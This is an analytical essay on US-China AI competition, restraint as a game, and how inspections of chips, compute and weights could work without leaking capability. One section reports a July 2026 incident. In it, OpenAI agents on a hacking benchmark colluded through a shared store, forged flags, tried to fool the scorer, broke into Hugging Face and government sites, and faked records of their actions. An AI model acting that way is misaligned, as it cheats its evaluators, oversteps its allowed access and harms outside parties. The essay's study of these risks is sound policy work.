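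Policies meant to make AI safer and policies meant to outcompete a rival overlap when a government regulates its own companies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine the US government forcing American developers to guard their model weights better so that China can't copy them. The motive would be rivalry, but the same protections would also keep out terrorists and criminals. Rules that stop models from helping with biological weapons would likewise protect people in other countries, whatever the government's reason for adopting them.

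The policies conflict when safety requires giving the rival something, such as a list of flaws, a detailed test result or access to the model. A government that puts the nation first will usually refuse. It may also accept more danger from its own systems. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes how the first risk analyses, made for nuclear systems during the Cold War, set the levels of risk that societies accept from military technology. Governments have not agreed on such thresholds for AI, and the paper warns that any future thresholds could be too weak. Officials who fear losing a race have a reason to allow more risk.

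### What would the theory predict for 2026?

All three of Sears's conditions pointed towards rivalry in 2026. Chinese models were months behind American ones, close enough for each government to worry about its position. In Washington, the departments in charge of sanctions and export controls had more power than anyone whose job was AI safety. Trump openly wanted to keep the American lead. Sears's account implies that, under these conditions, warnings on behalf of humanity would not make either government restrain its own best models, and each would aim exceptional measures at its rival.

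In September OpenAI's chief scientist called for voluntary slowdowns until companies had common safety standards. Trump and the Chinese foreign ministry both dismissed such calls, and two months later Washington introduced the remote access rule.

The AI dialogue, the planned incident channel and the understanding in Shenzhen are harder for the theory to explain. *Against Aschenbrenner* quotes Sears's definition of failure as a response by states that isn't "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". An incident channel almost certainly falls short of that, so Sears could count 2026 as a failure whatever the diplomats achieved. That makes the year's diplomacy weak evidence for the theory. A stronger test would come if Washington and Beijing accepted matching limits on their own models while both still called AI a matter of national security.

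In 2025, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells made the more precise claim that national security thinking would help cooperation when each state fears the danger for itself, as with cyberattacks or biological weapons in private hands, and hurt it when the aim is to beat a rival. This is close to what happened in 2026, when the two governments talked about incidents and testing but left chips and limits on training alone. Officials described the incident channel as a way to report threats to national security, so the language of security may have made it easier for both governments to accept. But the trade truce alone could also explain these events.

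A harder challenge is that official language may not matter much. Perhaps the two governments compete because each could seriously hurt the other, and their language follows from that. A good test would be a period when the language changed but the rivalry didn't, and the year after Trump returned to office comes fairly close. Official talk moved away from shared safety and towards winning, which should have led to tighter chip controls if language drives policy. Washington instead allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20 and then the more powerful H200. Nvidia's revenue and the fight over rare earths seem to have influenced policy more than the language did.

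### What if the threat is real?

The most serious objection to this argument is that the term "securitization" makes a real danger sound like mere rhetoric. China's armed forces want AI for surveillance, cyber operations and weapons, and more computing power would help them get it. An American official who ignored this danger for fear of exaggerating it would be doing the job badly.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain that an issue is securitized when someone has persuaded an audience to treat it as a threat to survival, whether the threat is real or imaginary. So the fact that Washington has securitized chips doesn't show that the controls are mistaken. Chinese commentators who use the word as an accusation still have to show that the military danger is small or that the controls do little about it.

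The theory can separate the danger from the response to it. Even if Chinese military use is a grave threat, Washington could still ban all advanced chip exports, cap their number, or license them with conditions. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer managing risks through ordinary regulation, which they think is easier to sustain and leaves more room for cooperation. The January 2026 rules for the H200, with their volume limits and customer screening, roughly apply this approach to chips.

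Supporters of tighter controls reasonably reply that managing a risk requires information. American inspectors cannot check whether a Chinese data centre is training a chatbot or a targeting system, so the conditions depend on the word of Chinese buyers, who may not be free to refuse their own army. Much of the disagreement stems from this inability to check. If outsiders could reliably tell military computing from civilian computing, Washington could treat the first as a security matter and the second as trade. As long as they can't, even an honest American official will see a possible military use in every large cluster in China, and a Chinese official has the same reason to worry about American ones.

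## If loss of control threatens both, why is restraint disputed?

Most of the dispute over chips is about what the other country would do with powerful AI. Loss of control is a different danger, because a system that disobeyed its developers would also disobey the army or ministry that paid for it. Neither country's military wants that. Brundage and Werner take it as obvious that both countries want humanity to survive, but they think American and Chinese interests diverge over less extreme outcomes, where one country could gain more than the other.

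The harm would also be hard to keep inside one country. A system that escaped from a laboratory in California could attack any computer within its reach over the internet, and Chinese and American hospitals run much of the same software. So each government has reason to care how carefully the other's laboratories work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In January, Biden's former national security adviser still treated a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its creators didn't intend, as something to imagine when "looking further ahead" (Sullivan, 2026, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). A limited real case occurred six months later. Agents run by OpenAI, which are AI systems that carry out many-step tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and datasets from many countries, including China.

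The best account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On 8 July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. To pass, an agent must break into a target program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret code, called a flag. OpenAI had mistakenly given some agents impossible tasks.

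OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, and some discovered they could use it to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to forge the flags. They wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer.

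That led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. One agent found working login details exposed on the internet. On 11 July the agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's server return data it shouldn't have, and that afternoon they began running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part.

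The agents' readiness to join is more worrying than the hacking itself. More than 90 percent of those active on the board during the main phase of the attack took part. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they went ahead because it would help the group. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt. The agents also practised faking records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some successful fakes, all on a small scale.

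This was loss of control in the sense that the agents acted against their developer's intentions, but it is much less clear that nobody could have stopped them. The attack faded by 12 July because many of the agents' runs had ended and the break-in had revealed nothing useful about the scorer. The agents were also trying to pass a test, not to seize power.

The three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, worked from data the company supplied, and let it redact anything that wasn't public. They used other AI agents to help analyse the data, and SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes their caveat that these agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. They took no payment, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Cotra, writing for herself in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging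 Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

Besides targeting Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal and several US government sites, and similar reports about other laboratories followed, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The Australian case is a small example of an American company's agents causing trouble in an allied country.

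### What would it cost to lower the risk?

OpenAI could stop setting impossible tasks and close the shared store without slowing its research much. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If the researchers are right, developers need to slow training so they have time to understand one generation of agents before building a stronger one.

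Two developments persuaded Anthropic's chief executive to call for a slowdown. One was the July attack, and the other was that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to twelve months badly aligned agents might be able to set up lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

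Automated AI research is probably the hardest thing to ask a government to slow down. It is dangerous because people may understand less and less of what their systems are building, but it is also the most valuable part of the contested technology. It is the capability most likely to turn a small lead into a large one, since a country that uses AI to improve its AI systems gets better at everything that depends on them.

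Hacking raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. The skill that agents used to get into Hugging Face is close to what an intelligence agency would want them to have.

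The delay Amodei wants is also long compared with the American lead. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump put the American lead in September at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". The Commerce Department estimated that one leading Chinese model was about eight months behind. If the United States slowed by two years and China didn't slow at all, the lead would be gone by any of these estimates.

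### Racing and restraint as a game

Suppose that two countries each choose to race or to show restraint. If one races alone, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead. A catastrophe costs each of them 100, whichever country's system causes it. The chance of a catastrophe is q if one country races and p if both do, and for simplicity it is zero if neither does. The numbers are only illustrative. Each country's expected result is then:

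| This country's choice | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restraint | 0 | −10 − 100q |
| Racing | 10 − 100q | −100p |

Say that the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if one country races and 8 percent if both do:

| q = 0.05, p = 0.08 | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restraint | 0 | −15 |
| Racing | +5 | −8 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing brings 5 instead of 0, and if the rival races, racing loses 8 instead of 15. Both countries therefore race and lose 8 each, although both would be better off if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a country certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by racing. Restraint could last if the countries faced the same choice every year and each could quickly detect the other's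 racing and respond, but a single promise wouldn't be enough.

Now raise the chances to 12 and 15 percent:

| q = 0.12, p = 0.15 | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restraint | 0 | −22 |
| Racing | −2 | −15 |

Now a country does better to hold back if its rival does, since racing alone would lose 2. A treaty does not need to punish racing, because each side prefers restraint as long as the other keeps to it. This is an assurance game, often called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare.

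The temptation to race alone disappeared because q passed 10 percent. Racing alone brings a prize of 10 and an expected loss of 100q, so it stops being worthwhile once q exceeds the prize divided by the loss from a catastrophe. A smaller prize or a worse catastrophe would have the same effect as a higher q. But if both governments valued winning at 30, q would have to pass 30 percent before either was content to hold back.

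Mutual racing is still stable at 12 and 15 percent. If the rival is already racing, joining in adds only 3 points of expected damage, while staying behind means a loss of 10. A government can sincerely fear losing control and still race because it expects its rival to.

If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability t, its own expected result is −22(1 − t) from holding back and −2t − 15(1 − t) from racing. Holding back is better when t is above 7/9, so each government has to be about 78 percent sure that the other will hold back. If the danger rose to 20 percent with one racer and 23 percent with two, 41 percent would be enough. Greater danger lowers the trust required, but doubt can still wreck the agreement. Any way of checking what the rival is doing is therefore valuable, if it doesn't give away capability.

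Restraint also requires both governments to be persuaded of the danger. If Beijing believes the 12 and 15 percent figures but Washington believes 5 and 8, Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing's best reply, if it realises this, is to race too and lose 15 instead of 22.

Both countries do worst when the danger is just below the threshold. If it is 9 percent when one country races and 12 percent when both do, racing alone still gains 1 point, so both race and each loses 12. If the danger were 1 or 2 percent, they would still race but lose far less. Nobody knows the true figures to within a factor of ten, so nobody can say with confidence which of these situations the United States and China are in.

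#### Where the game is too simple

In the game, racing is equally dangerous whichever side does it, an assumption that favours restraint more than it should. But many American officials expect Chinese developers to be more careless, and a Chinese official who has read about what happened in July might think the same of OpenAI. Each side would then see the other's racing as more dangerous than its own.

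The game also assumes that a second racer adds little danger. If most of the danger came from two programmes pushing each other to hurry, the chance of losing control might be 5 percent with one racer and 20 percent with two. A country whose rival was racing would then do better to hold back and lose 15 than to race and lose 20. But each would still want to be the only one racing, so both might commit to it early and publicly, hoping the other would give way.

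The value of winning the race and the risk of losing control of AI may also rise together. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should assume that Washington would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. People who justify racing by saying that AI will decide everything raise their estimate of the value of winning, but usually not their estimate of the chance of losing control.

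### Two governments against slowing down

Trump has rejected restraint mostly by denying that the danger is large. After Xi's visit in September, he said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". He told Jensen Huang of Nvidia that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. He also suggested that the critics were playing into the hands of others, possibly including China. In the game's terms, he thinks the prize is large and q is small.

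Trump hasn't been entirely consistent about AI's risks. In January 2025 he talked about AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away". At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). In the same speech he ruled out anything that would "control or stifle" it. That leaves negotiators little to work with, though he doesn't quite deny that there is a risk.

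Beijing takes nearly the opposite view of the danger but reaches the same conclusion about slowing down. In China's account of the September talks, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Mint reports that China's internet regulator has updated its AI safety framework to stress watching for progress that outruns people's ability to control it. Yet when American executives asked for a slowdown, the foreign ministry answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (Xinhua, 2026, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*).

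The dispute is less contradictory than it looks because the slowdown proposed by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, came with conditions. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes his warning that a "Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger", from an essay in which he also asked for continued limits on chip sales. In the restraint game, both countries give up the same thing. Amodei's proposal would have the leader slow down a little while its rival stayed short of chips, which to Beijing looks like the outcome where China holds back and America doesn't. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* concludes that his support for tighter export controls made AI safety "inseparable" from the contest over technology. That describes this episode well, but it is too sweeping as a general claim.

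Amodei would answer that chip controls let American companies slow down without being overtaken. If China could buy as many chips as it liked, Chinese developers could catch up during the slowdown and then set the pace themselves. Whether that persuades anyone depends on whether the United States actually slows down, and Trump has said it won't.

In an editorial quoted by Mint, Global Times went beyond its usual argument about containment and said that shutting China out of global AI innovation would raise the "risks of loss of control" everywhere. More researchers might find more flaws, and an isolated industry would learn less from others' accidents. But the newspaper gave no reason to think that the benefits of including China outweigh the danger from having more developers at the frontier.

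### What the companies are asking for

Amodei's plan has three stages. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needs pacing and promised to admit evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither statement endorsed the full plan and that both men's companies are still investing heavily in stronger models.

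The American companies face a version of the same problem among themselves. Amodei says that some of the most useful ways for them to coordinate are legally difficult and would need government support, which would have to come from the Trump administration.

There are also reasons for suspicion. Anthropic has filed confidentially for a possible stock market listing, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "marketing ploy" as one reading of Amodei's essay, though he chooses to take Amodei at his word. Alberto also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, so a slowdown would tend to preserve their position. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its competitors to race too.

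Commercial motives don't explain everyone's worry. According to VOA, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Meta isn't one of the two leaders that a slowdown would protect. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared Wang's essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Her demands go much further than anything Amodei has proposed, and they show that not all Americans share the president's view on slowing down.

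### Is the risk overstated?

One sceptical answer is that AI is what some researchers call a "normal" technology, which will take decades to spread through the economy. Sullivan mentions this view alongside the opposite one, that an explosion of superintelligence is only a few years away. If the slow view is right, people will have time to notice and fix failures, and q is small enough that racing is tolerable. The July attack can support this view, since nobody died, the agents misunderstood the test they were trying to cheat on, and part of the cause was an employer's mistake in setting the tasks.

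The way the mistake grew weakens the sceptical reading. A few badly set tasks led to a coordinated attack by 700 agents on a company unconnected to the test, and most of the agents that came across the plan joined it. More capable agents might make fewer clumsy errors but be no more inclined to refuse. The incident makes it hard to call the whole danger a hoax, though it doesn't establish that a catastrophe is likely.

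Other sceptics accept the risk but think each country can manage its own. Amodei (2026) gives this view some support in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see inside them, and whether they will hold one back when something looks wrong. Developers can do all of that at home. China already regulates its AI companies closely while refusing outside limits on their progress, and Washington could regulate its own companies without an agreement with Beijing.

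A country can act alone on safeguards that benefit it more than they burden it, and there are probably more of these than either government has adopted. But a careful country is still exposed to a careless one, as the Australian government discovered with an American company's agents. And a country that holds back a stronger model for a year on its own bears the full disadvantage of the delay but gets only part of the protection. In his objection to Amodei, thezvi accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that good engineering with moderate caution will be enough for much stronger ones.

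The disagreement over restraint would be easier to settle if both governments had the same evidence. The best documented incidents of 2026 come from American companies, and the investigators published their findings, so Chinese officials can read them. American officials have no comparable report on a failure inside a Chinese laboratory. If China ever shared one through the planned incident channel, it might change their estimate of the danger more than another American warning would.

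## Can safety methods and checks avoid giving away capability?

Much safety work risks giving away capability. If a Chinese laboratory told Washington honestly how its agents had escaped, it would probably also reveal something about how it trains them. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, and an inspector checking whether a rival is keeping an agreement may learn much more than that. If either leak is large, safety cooperation transfers contested technology even when no chips are exchanged.

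### Locks for the other side's bombs

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents it from detonating until someone enters a code held by higher authority. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, largely because it kept bombs in allied countries, where someone might have used one without the president's permission. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so Washington told Moscow how the locks worked. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that Washington shared only basic designs, which it could explain without exposing anything sensitive about its warheads.

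Washington refused the same help to Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998. American officials worried that extremists might seize a Pakistani bomb, and they paid for other kinds of security. But they feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch, raising the total risk, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). They also worried that sharing locks could violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the nuclear powers to help other countries make nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling the bomb.

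Jeffrey Ding compared American decisions about sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia, and argues that much depends on how complicated the technology is. A competent engineer can build a simple lock after hearing the principle, so sharing the idea is enough. Later safety systems were tied closely to the design of the warhead, and much of the skill behind them was never written down. Sharing that skill takes long contact between engineers, who also have to learn what they can discuss without revealing secrets about their own weapons. American and Russian laboratories built up such contact in the 1990s. American and Chinese laboratories had begun to do the same, but their exchanges collapsed at the end of the decade amid accusations of Chinese espionage.

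Four cases are too few to separate the effect of engineers' contacts from the effect of politics, and Russia in the 1990s was much less of a rival than the Soviet Union had been. Still, Ding's explanation fits the odd fact that the United States shared the locks with the Soviet Union, its most dangerous enemy, but withheld them from Pakistan, which it was paying to fight terrorists.

If he is right, Washington and Beijing could exchange a simple test for dangerous behaviour now, while a training method that depends on engineers' judgement would need years of groundwork. Some of that groundwork exists. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese scientists publish together more than those of any other two countries, and in AI safety China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner. But such ties can weaken. The two governments opened a joint nuclear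 security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, and NTI (2026) reports that rivalry has since derailed official work on the subject. Experts from both countries still met there in July 2026, without their governments.

### Better brakes

RAND applies the worry from the Pakistani case to AI, arguing that sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations drive faster and more dangerously. An army that doesn't trust its AI keeps it out of the command post, but it might use a somewhat safer system there that was still unreliable enough to start a crisis.

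Suppose a safety method cuts the chance of a serious accident by 25 percent each time a system is used. If the rival then uses the system a third more often, the total danger is back where it started, because 0.75 × 1.33 is about 1. If the rival uses it 50 percent more often, the total danger rises by about an eighth, which leaves everyone worse off even though the method works as intended.

Safety methods can also raise capability directly. RAND describes three ways:

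- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. It can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and it can just as well teach a model to be useful or to repeat Communist Party ideology.
- A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can become a training exercise, because it supplies both the problems and the scores.
- Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Those help developers who are short of chips, as Chinese developers are.

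Human feedback is a weaker example than it looks, since American companies published the method years ago and Chinese developers already use it. The cyber test is more troubling because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass a hacking test, and a large set of well-made hacking problems is a good way to teach a model to hack.

RAND considers the objection that China's researchers will find most of these methods anyway. It accepts that withholding them may only delay their discovery, but argues that a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. That argument is reasonable for a new training method, but much less persuasive for a way to spot a warning sign, such as a model faking the record of its actions, because keeping it from China for a few months would protect nobody.

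Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. If a technical exchange looks too risky, officials can discuss broad approaches to testing instead of particular tests.

The rule is sensible, but nobody can measure a model's safety to the nearest 25 percent, and the two figures can swap when someone uses the technique for another purpose. The rule also counts only changes to the model, not changes in how people behave. Behaviour was the problem in the Pakistani case, since the locks would not have made the bombs more powerful. Similarly, a technique that adds no capability would pass Sheehan's test but could still lead a general to let a model make a decision he had kept for himself. The right response may be to pair the technique with a limit on where either side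 uses it, such as the human control over major military operations that Bessent announced in Shenzhen.

### Which research could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues, 22 researchers from universities and institutes that include Oxford and Mila in Quebec, compared four areas of technical safety research. They asked how far cooperation in each would carry four risks:

- It could push forward the most advanced AI everywhere, including dangerous abilities.
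- It could help a rival more than it helps the country sharing the work.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid that researchers study to judge the danger from AI hackers.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They judged two areas easier to cooperate on than the others. One is research on verification, meaning ways to confirm a claim about an AI system. For example, a method for proving how much compute a training run used does little to improve the model. The other is protocols, or agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for guarding model weights. These mostly record what both sides already know.

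Shared infrastructure and evaluations are harder cases. Computers provided for safety research can also train ordinary models, and tests of whether a model can help someone build biological or nuclear weapons may contain facts that a government keeps secret. Some tools are less sensitive. British and Singaporean software for running tests is public, and a network of government AI institutes used both in a joint exercise, though its members were mostly friendly countries.

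The researchers ranked the areas by judgement rather than measurement, and left assessing the benefits of each area for later work. Areas where cooperation is easy may also be less valuable. A common definition of an incident reveals almost nothing, but it wouldn't have stopped 700 agents from breaking into Hugging Face. RAND reaches a similar view through different reasoning, and adds that Americans could learn from China about incident reporting, since China's three main AI regulations at the time all required some.

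Agreeing on protocols also involves some rivalry. Bucknall and colleagues cite research finding that governments and companies use international standards to favour their own products. A standard that defined "secure" model weights around American chips, for example, would favour American chipmakers.

The researchers rank verification highly because they are assessing joint work on the method rather than a rival's use of it inside a working data centre. They acknowledge that inspectors there could learn details of the hardware and its weaknesses.

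### How much must an inspector see?

Governments could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm, yet they rarely do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is partly because inspections are dangerous. An inspection has to show enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains an advantage worth breaking the deal for. The paper finds the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a country can let the other side inspect.

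Their model has one country that might arm and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount they apply to the future, the first country keeps its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λT − k

Here k is the cost of a secret attempt to arm, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds before the other side can react. τ is the chance that the other side notices an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. T is what success is worth compared with being caught and punished, and S is the reward for staying in the deal. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

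With the made-up values S = 10, T = 30 and k = 1, an attempt that has a 20 percent chance of quick success carries a temptation of 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5 and an expected loss of 2 + 8τ. The deal therefore holds only if the watching side would catch at least 37.5 percent of attempts. If spies and satellites would catch only 20 percent, the country would have to admit inspectors.

If the chance of quick success rises to 30 percent, the temptation to cheat becomes 8 and the inspector must catch about 71 percent of cheating. A modest increase in the speed of cheating therefore nearly doubles the share that must be caught. This is a problem for AI, where a secret training run might take only a few months.

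The need to protect military secrets also limits the detection rate. Suppose that catching more than half of all attempts means letting inspectors into buildings where they would learn how to disable the country's defences. A deal that needs a detection rate of 37.5 percent is then possible, but one that needs 71 percent isn't.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s even though, they argue, it had nothing left to hide. It believed the United States was using what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed how weak its forces were, while France wouldn't accept limits without inspections. Limits on battleships succeeded because spies could check them from outside.

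The Iraqi case is relevant to China because Chinese officials already suspect that safety talks are a form of containment. They would be far more suspicious of an American inspector in a Huawei data centre. American companies would also distrust Chinese inspectors, with some reason, given their complaints about distillation and theft.

### The dead zone, and whether AI is in it

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why some technologies are much harder to inspect than others. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more that is unrelated to the inspection when armies and the economy use the technology widely.

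A study of 24 military technologies found that agreements almost never appeared where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widespread. The study calls this the "dead zone" and places cyber weapons, drones and, since about 1970, satellites in it. The Americans and Soviets tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so Moscow wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and Washington refused. Inspections might have settled the matter, but American officials weren't willing to accept the security risks, and a Reagan administration report warned that such inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

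Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are almost as hard to tell apart as those of AI, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology is rare and separate from the rest of the economy, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage, but Bonn still accepted the inspectors. Their inspections reassured Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

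AI seems to belong in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control it face "insurmountable challenges". They didn't test this, since their data cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them but not components such as microprocessors. They note that governments had little to gain from limiting components, so including them would have overstated the support for their theory.

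Their own cases also show that military and civilian uses can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers couldn't agree to freeze long-range missiles, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch pads. By the early 1970s missiles were kept in hardened silos and space rockets weren't, and the two governments signed limits that didn't require inspections. However, long-range rockets had too few uses to be in the dead zone.

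How much inspections would give away depends largely on what an agreement forbids. A ban on military AI would require inspectors to tell a targeting system from a system that counts cars, which may be impossible from outside. A cap on the size of training runs would avoid this problem because it would apply whatever the model was for. The naval treaties of the 1920s similarly limited the tonnage of battleships, wherever their owners meant to send them. Clusters of tens of thousands of advanced chips are also still uncommon, so inspecting them would expose less than inspecting every computer in the country. A size cap makes cheating easier to define, but it doesn't address what inspectors would learn inside the few buildings that house these clusters.

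| Object of inspection | What the inspector needs to know | What the inspector might also learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centre | Whether the owner declared it, and how much power it uses | Its customers, security systems and weak points |
| Chips | How many, of what type, and whether anyone has altered them | How quickly the country could train new models if the deal collapsed |
| Training run | How much compute it used and whether the developer followed the rules | The developer's methods, data and efficiency |
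| Model weights | Whether the model in use is the one that passed its tests | Everything, if the inspector can copy the file |

Weights are the most dangerous thing to show, but they are among the easier things to identify without revealing them. A developer can compute a short code from the file that changes if anyone alters a single weight. An inspector who has the code from a model tested in March can use it to confirm in June that the model is the same. The test itself is harder to keep private, because someone has to question the model and see its answers, and enough answers can be used for distillation. It is also hard to verify that the weights are well guarded. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an inspector may easily confirm that a building is secure enough to prevent chip theft, but weights need much stronger security, which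 is harder to confirm.

Politics can also shift these limits. In a later book, summarised by New Books Network, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during unrest can make arms control possible. If so, the prospects for inspecting data centres might change with the next American president even if the chips stay the same.

### What location checks and compute records would reveal

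To check where a chip is, a computer at a known location sends it a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with its own secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. That range would include a data centre in neighbouring Malaysia but exclude mainland China.

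Such a check identifies the chip and shows roughly where it is and that it is switched on, but not what it is computing. Checking one chip is harmless, but weekly checks on several hundred thousand would in effect map a country's data centres and record their growth, which would interest a military planner. An agreement would have to let China check American chips in the same way and let the United States check Huawei's. The Chip Security Act proposes location checks by the American side only.

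Inspectors could also count chips by their identification numbers and compare the total with the electricity a site uses, a technique that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls power accounting. An Nvidia H100 needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A site that declares 10,000 of them should draw about 15 megawatts. If the estimate can be wrong by 10 percent, the owner could hide about 1,000 extra chips:

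| Declared chips | Expected power | Chips that a 10 percent error could hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 10,000 |

A thousand hidden H100s would exceed the November export threshold of about 760, but that is far fewer than the roughly 37,000 needed to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. Power accounting might therefore be accurate enough to detect giant training runs, at least until a country had several very large sites, but too crude to detect small ones.

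An inspector would learn more from training records. Even a log that gives only the number of operations, the number of chips and the dates would reveal how well a developer keeps thousands of chips busy, which is part of the know-how that companies protect. Suppose that a developer reports 10^26 operations on 50,000 H100s in 60 days. At peak speed those chips could have done about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, so the developer got 39 percent of the possible work out of them. If the run had taken 90 days, the figure would have been 26 percent.

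Checks would give away less if they reported less. To enforce a cap on training runs, an inspector needs to know only whether a run stayed below the limit. Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and international experts developed a similar check for nuclear material. Their equipment measured plutonium inside a sealed container and showed only whether it met an agreed standard, so the inspector never saw the shape of a warhead part. The governments never put the equipment into regular use.

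### Whose device is it?

A device that outputs only yes or no is useful if both sides trust it, but each has a different reason not to. The inspected country fears that the device secretly transmits all the data it can access. The inspecting country fears that the other has rigged it to give false answers. Bucknall and colleagues call hidden flaws that allow false answers "verification backdoors", and even jointly built devices can have them.

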